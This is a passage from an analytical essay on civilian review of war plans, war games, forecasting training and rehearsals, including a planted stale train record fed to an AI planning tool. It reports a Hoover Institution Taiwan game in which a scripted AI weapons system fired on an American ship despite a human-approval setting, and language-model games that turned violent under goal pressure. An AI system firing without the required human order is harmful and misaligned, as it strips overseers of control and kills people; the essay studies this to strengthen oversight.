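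According to the same report, military leaders had asked for this civilian review. General Lee Butler pushed for it from the Joint Staff and then, as head of Strategic Air Command, promised to examine every target himself. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was willing to spend time understanding the subject. The White House contributed little. Early the next year, when Cheney had a very small group re-examine the war plans, the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted critics who thought the subject too large for the Pentagon alone. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) argues that Strategic Command, which took over nuclear planning in 1992, later regained much of its influence through its expertise. It adds that very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the plan.

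Giving civilians better information may therefore not be enough. *Principals with Agency* (2022) compares American decisions about special forces, where officers had nearly all the expertise, with decisions about cyber operations and nuclear policy, where presidents had other credible advisers. In all three areas, civilians ended up adopting what the military preferred. Barack Obama took office determined to reduce the role of nuclear weapons and heard many competing arguments, but the military still got the outcome it favoured. The article's explanation is that opposing military advice is politically damaging, while following it protects a leader from blame. Three cases cannot prove that, and a president may also defer because the officers have persuaded him. But if civilians review a plan with no intention of insisting on changes, they will mostly still defer to the military, though with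 a better understanding of the plan.

### Contingency plans today

For conventional wars, a 1986 American law requires the defense secretary, with the president's approval, to give the chairman of the Joint Chiefs written guidance for contingency plans. The under secretary for policy, a civilian, helps write the guidance and review the plans. Under a system the Pentagon introduced in the 2000s, a regional commander brings a major plan to the secretary or senior civilians several times as the staff develops it. They discuss the assumptions before anyone writes the details, then the general concept, then the finished plan, and they return to it when circumstances change. A minister in Sazonov's position would have had a good chance of learning at an early meeting that no plan for partial mobilisation existed.

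Even intense review of a war plan can miss important things, as it did before the Iraq war. In late 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, asked to see the existing invasion plan, which called for around half a million troops. He questioned its assumptions for more than a year and got a smaller and much faster operation. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, roughly as the revised plan intended, but the insurgency that followed surprised the U.S. government. Rumsfeld had mostly asked about what American forces would do, and much less about what Iraqis would do once their government had fallen.

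Software can also change between plan reviews. If civilians review a plan every two years and the staff adopts new language models within 30 days of their release, as Hegseth's memorandum requires, officers adapting the plan in a crisis may use tools that no reviewer has considered. At each meeting, reviewers could ask which steps of the plan depend on a program and how the staff would carry them out if the program were unavailable or wrong.

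### SIGMA and Proud Prophet

People examine documents in a plan review, but in a war game they have to make choices while an opposing team reacts. *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that train people from games meant to answer a question. It notes that some games of the second kind explore an unfamiliar problem, while others are for repeated play.

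The SIGMA games of the early 1960s simulated a war in Vietnam. In April 1964, officials playing North Vietnam responded to American bombing by sending more men south. The Joint Chiefs' gaming staff ran another round in September with more senior players, including Bundy and General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief. Bombing again failed to make Hanoi give in. Six months later, the United States began sustained bombing and landed Marines. North Vietnam sent more men south, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the country.

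So the players had seen something close to the real outcome, and some of them then helped bring it about. The games failed despite having a senior audience. One difficulty was that the players could draw different lessons from them. LeMay, who wanted heavy bombing from the outset, took the failure of gradual bombing in the game as an argument for hitting harder. Bundy and his colleagues were also unwilling to accept the main alternative, probably the defeat of South Vietnam. A game can show that a policy may fail without making the alternatives more attractive.

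Proud Prophet, played in June 1983, is the usual example of a game that changed policy. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, took part in secret, and the players used real war plans. The players tried to keep a nuclear war limited but failed, and the game ended in catastrophe. Paul Bracken, a political scientist who was there, wrote in *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) that the shock led the Reagan administration to give up several ideas, including early limited nuclear strikes, and to moderate its language.

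Bracken's recollection is the main evidence for this influence, and nobody has published an order or directive that cites the game. Reagan had already said in a radio address in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The war scare of 1983 came between the game and his conciliatory speech of January 1984, so it may explain the change of tone equally well. Weinberger and Vessey may have learned something important about their plans from the game, but its effect on policy is unproven.

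### An AI system in a Taiwan game

In the autumn of 2025, Joshua Keating, a Vox journalist, took part in a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution about a Chinese-American crisis over Taiwan. He describes it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). Congressional-style staffers and China specialists in a Washington conference room played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, who had to advise President Xi Jinping.

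In a war game, after a near miss between a Chinese militia and an American helicopter, a naval commander asked for permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the area, distinguish friend from foe and fire at threats. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The players argued, then approved it on condition that it would fire only on a final human order. A few days later, it malfunctioned and fired on an American ship, killing some of the people aboard. The United States moved towards an alliance with Taiwan, and China and the United States came close to war.

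The organisers had written the malfunction into the script, so it is not evidence of how often such systems fail. But the players were surprised by their own side. They had assumed the human-approval setting guaranteed that the weapon would not fire without an order, and it did not. A leader who had played the game would have good reason to ask an engineer what physically prevents the weapon from firing without that order.

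The players would also have needed to know more about the 95% figure. If the ships tracked 200 contacts a day and the system classified each one separately, it would make about ten mistakes daily. Like Maven's accuracy figures, the percentage doesn't show which kind of mistake the system tends to make.

Every group in the game kept human approval switched on, however dangerous the crisis became. That is mildly encouraging, though Chinese generals may not behave like the American players. The game also looked only at how AI might escalate a crisis. In October 2025, experts on a public Hoover Institution panel considered how AI might stabilise a crisis as well as escalate it.

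### Why one game gives no probability

A single war game can show that an outcome is possible, but it provides little evidence of how likely that outcome is in a real crisis. Suppose a game about Taiwan ends in nuclear war. Even if only one such game in twenty ended that way, the organisers might happen to play that one first.

Repeating a war game makes its results more reliable. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's war games, devised a nuclear crisis game in 2018 that former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers, among others, have played 115 times, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. If half of 115 independent games ended in nuclear use, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* points out that most war games have few runs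 and many uncontrolled variables, because they are expensive to run. Its own games with language models turned violent only after the designers gave one side the goal of settling the dispute on that side's terms.

Even 10,000 runs would leave a larger difficulty. The chance of war in a given year is:

P(war) = P(crisis) × P(war | crisis) + P(no crisis) × P(war | no crisis)

A game starts with the crisis already under way, so it can inform only P(war | crisis), the chance of war once that crisis has begun, and not the chance of the crisis itself. Its results also apply only to those players under those rules, and real leaders may be more careful when real people will die. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) describes a three-move game in which China had invaded Taiwan by the last move. The organisers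 designed the moves to make the teams think about managing escalation and ending a war, so the invasion is not a forecast.

In their War on the Rocks article, Panda and Reddie write that much of the value of a game played once or twice lies in how the players reach their decisions. Such games are also good for finding problems. If a hidden flaw in a plan shows up in one game out of five, a single game has a 20% chance of exposing it, and ten independent games have an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰). How often the flaw would show up no longer matters once it has been found, because the staff can check the plan itself.

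### Training forecasters

Forecasters do try to give probabilities, and researchers have measured how much training helps them. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, ran the Good Judgment Project in a tournament that an American intelligence research agency held from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a leader losing office by a certain date. The researchers randomly chose some of them for about an hour of training in starting from base rates, combining several estimates and avoiding common reasoning errors.

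Each forecast's score was the square of the difference between the probability and the result, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened scored 0.09, and one who gave it 30% scored 0.49, so lower scores are better. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that forecasters who had an hour of training scored 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters in each of the four years.

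Surprise attacks are a much harder case. Imagine 1,000 monthly forecasts of whether a neighbour will attack, with one real attack among them. A lazy analyst answers 0% every time and gets an average score of 0.001. A careful analyst usually answers 1% but raises it to 30% just before the attack, and averages about 0.0006. Both scores look almost perfect, and the difference between them depends on a single month. If the careful analyst had also said 30% in five months without an attack, her score would be worse than the lazy analyst's. In much the same way, Israel's expensive alert of May 1973 raised the standing of the general who had doubted it.

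An agency would thus need several attacks to learn from scores alone whether its training had helped it forecast them. The habits that training teaches may still be worth having, because an analyst who starts with the base rate and adjusts it in steps is less likely to treat one alarm as near-certain evidence of an attack. But the 6 to 11% improvement was measured on questions that resolved within months, where forecasters could soon see their mistakes.

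Questions about one's own side are more like those in the tournament. A staff can forecast how many of 50 target records will prove out of date when rechecked, or how many trains will be available on Monday, and learn the answer within days. Few governments seem to have used forecasting this way, though it would give them frequent practice and show how well their officers know their own systems.

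### How rehearsals mislead

Practising one scenario can make people worse at recognising another. For example, the Israeli soldiers on the Gaza border in 2023 had trained for disturbances at the fence. Organisers can also protect a favourite scenario from the opposing team. In Millennium Challenge, a large American exercise in 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy forces. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception and sank 16 American ships with missiles and small boats. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. This was defensible because thousands of people still had training to complete, but Van Riper objected that the exercise could no longer test the concepts it was meant to test.

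Exercises can also confuse staff. On 11 September 2001, when air traffic controllers reported a hijacking, an officer at the north-eastern air-defence headquarters asked whether it was real or part of an exercise, because one was under way that week. The commission that investigated the attacks nevertheless found that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more people than usual were on duty.

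Leaders often don't take part in war games. Reagan received his first full briefing on the nuclear war plans on 26 February 1982, more than a year after he took office, according to History News Network's *Reagan's Nuclear War Briefing Declassified*. The briefing came on the eve of IVY LEAGUE 82, an exercise for practising decisions in a nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* reports that one of his aides considered it essential to educate him about the American and Soviet war plans. In the exercise, however, former secretary of state William Rogers played the president while Reagan watched part of it. Besides lack of time, a president has other reasons not to play, because his choices might leak or his officers might take them as a promise. But the officers then learn how a substitute decides, and the president learns less about what it is like to choose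 among three options in a few minutes.

An adversary's exercises can also hide preparations for an attack. Warsaw Pact armies exercised in and around Czechoslovakia through the summer of 1968 before invading it in August. Russian troops were in Belarus for an announced exercise in February 2022, stayed after its official end and drove towards Kyiv four days later. Egypt in 1973 and Hamas in 2023 used repeated exercises to similar effect. If an army has massed for exercises nineteen times without attacking, an analyst who relies only on frequency will put the chance of an attack next time at about 5%, and the enemy can make the same calculation. The analyst has to look for something an army needs for a war but not for an exercise, such as stocks of blood, because watching more exercises doesn't help.

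### A rehearsal with a stale record

A rehearsal that includes an AI system can be short. Suppose the invented prime minister's general staff has now written a plan to call up only the two border districts. The plan needs 60 spare trains. A planning tool searches the staff's files and produces a one-page summary for the cabinet. On a separate copy of the system, two organisers replace the current train record with one from eight months ago, before the railway lent 40 of the trains to another region. The tool finds the old record and lists the two-district option as ready.

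The organisers tell nobody else about the record. They label every page as exercise material and keep the altered copy off the working network, because in 1979 a simulated attack reached the live screens of the American warning system. The staff prepares its papers as it would in a crisis. The prime minister and the defence minister attend the meeting in person for 45 minutes. Observers note who first doubts the record, when, and what that person does about it.

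| Who finds the stale record | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst who opens the file behind the summary | 50 minutes before the meeting | The staff corrects the page and the ministers never see the mistake |
| An adviser who asks how old the train figures are | 10 minutes into the meeting | The decision waits 20 minutes for a call to the railway section |
| A railway officer who receives the order | An hour after the decision | The government has to withdraw an order that the neighbour may have noticed |
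| Nobody | The organisers reveal it at the end | In a real crisis, reservists would be standing on platforms |

A better model would not correct a failure to consult the right people or to pass on what they know. If the railway officer finds the error, the government already employed someone who knew the answer, and the simplest remedy is to show him the page before the meeting. If an analyst sees the old date but has no way to tell the cabinet office, the fault resembles the one at Minab, where a note about the school was in a system that the target planners did not use.

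People who expect a trick will check everything, so the organisers should leave the records unaltered in about half the rehearsals and count how often participants challenge a correct one. Each challenge takes time, and a cabinet that questioned every line would not decide in time. The organisers should also vary the deadline and the subject. An outdated record of the neighbour's bridging equipment would test how the staff handles evidence about the adversary, but the rehearsal would not show whether ministers could guess the neighbour's real intentions, because the organisers invent the ones used in it.

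The results would still be rough. If 3 out of 12 teams found the record before the order went out, the best estimate of the success rate would be 25%, but anything from about 5% to 57% would be consistent with the result. The government could learn more from the nine failures if they had a common cause, such as missing dates on the tool's summary. The staff could then add a date beside each figure, plant a different record and see whether the next few teams find it sooner. If the prime minister sends a deputy, the rehearsal still tests the analysts and the railway section, but nobody finds out whether the prime minister would have asked about the trains.
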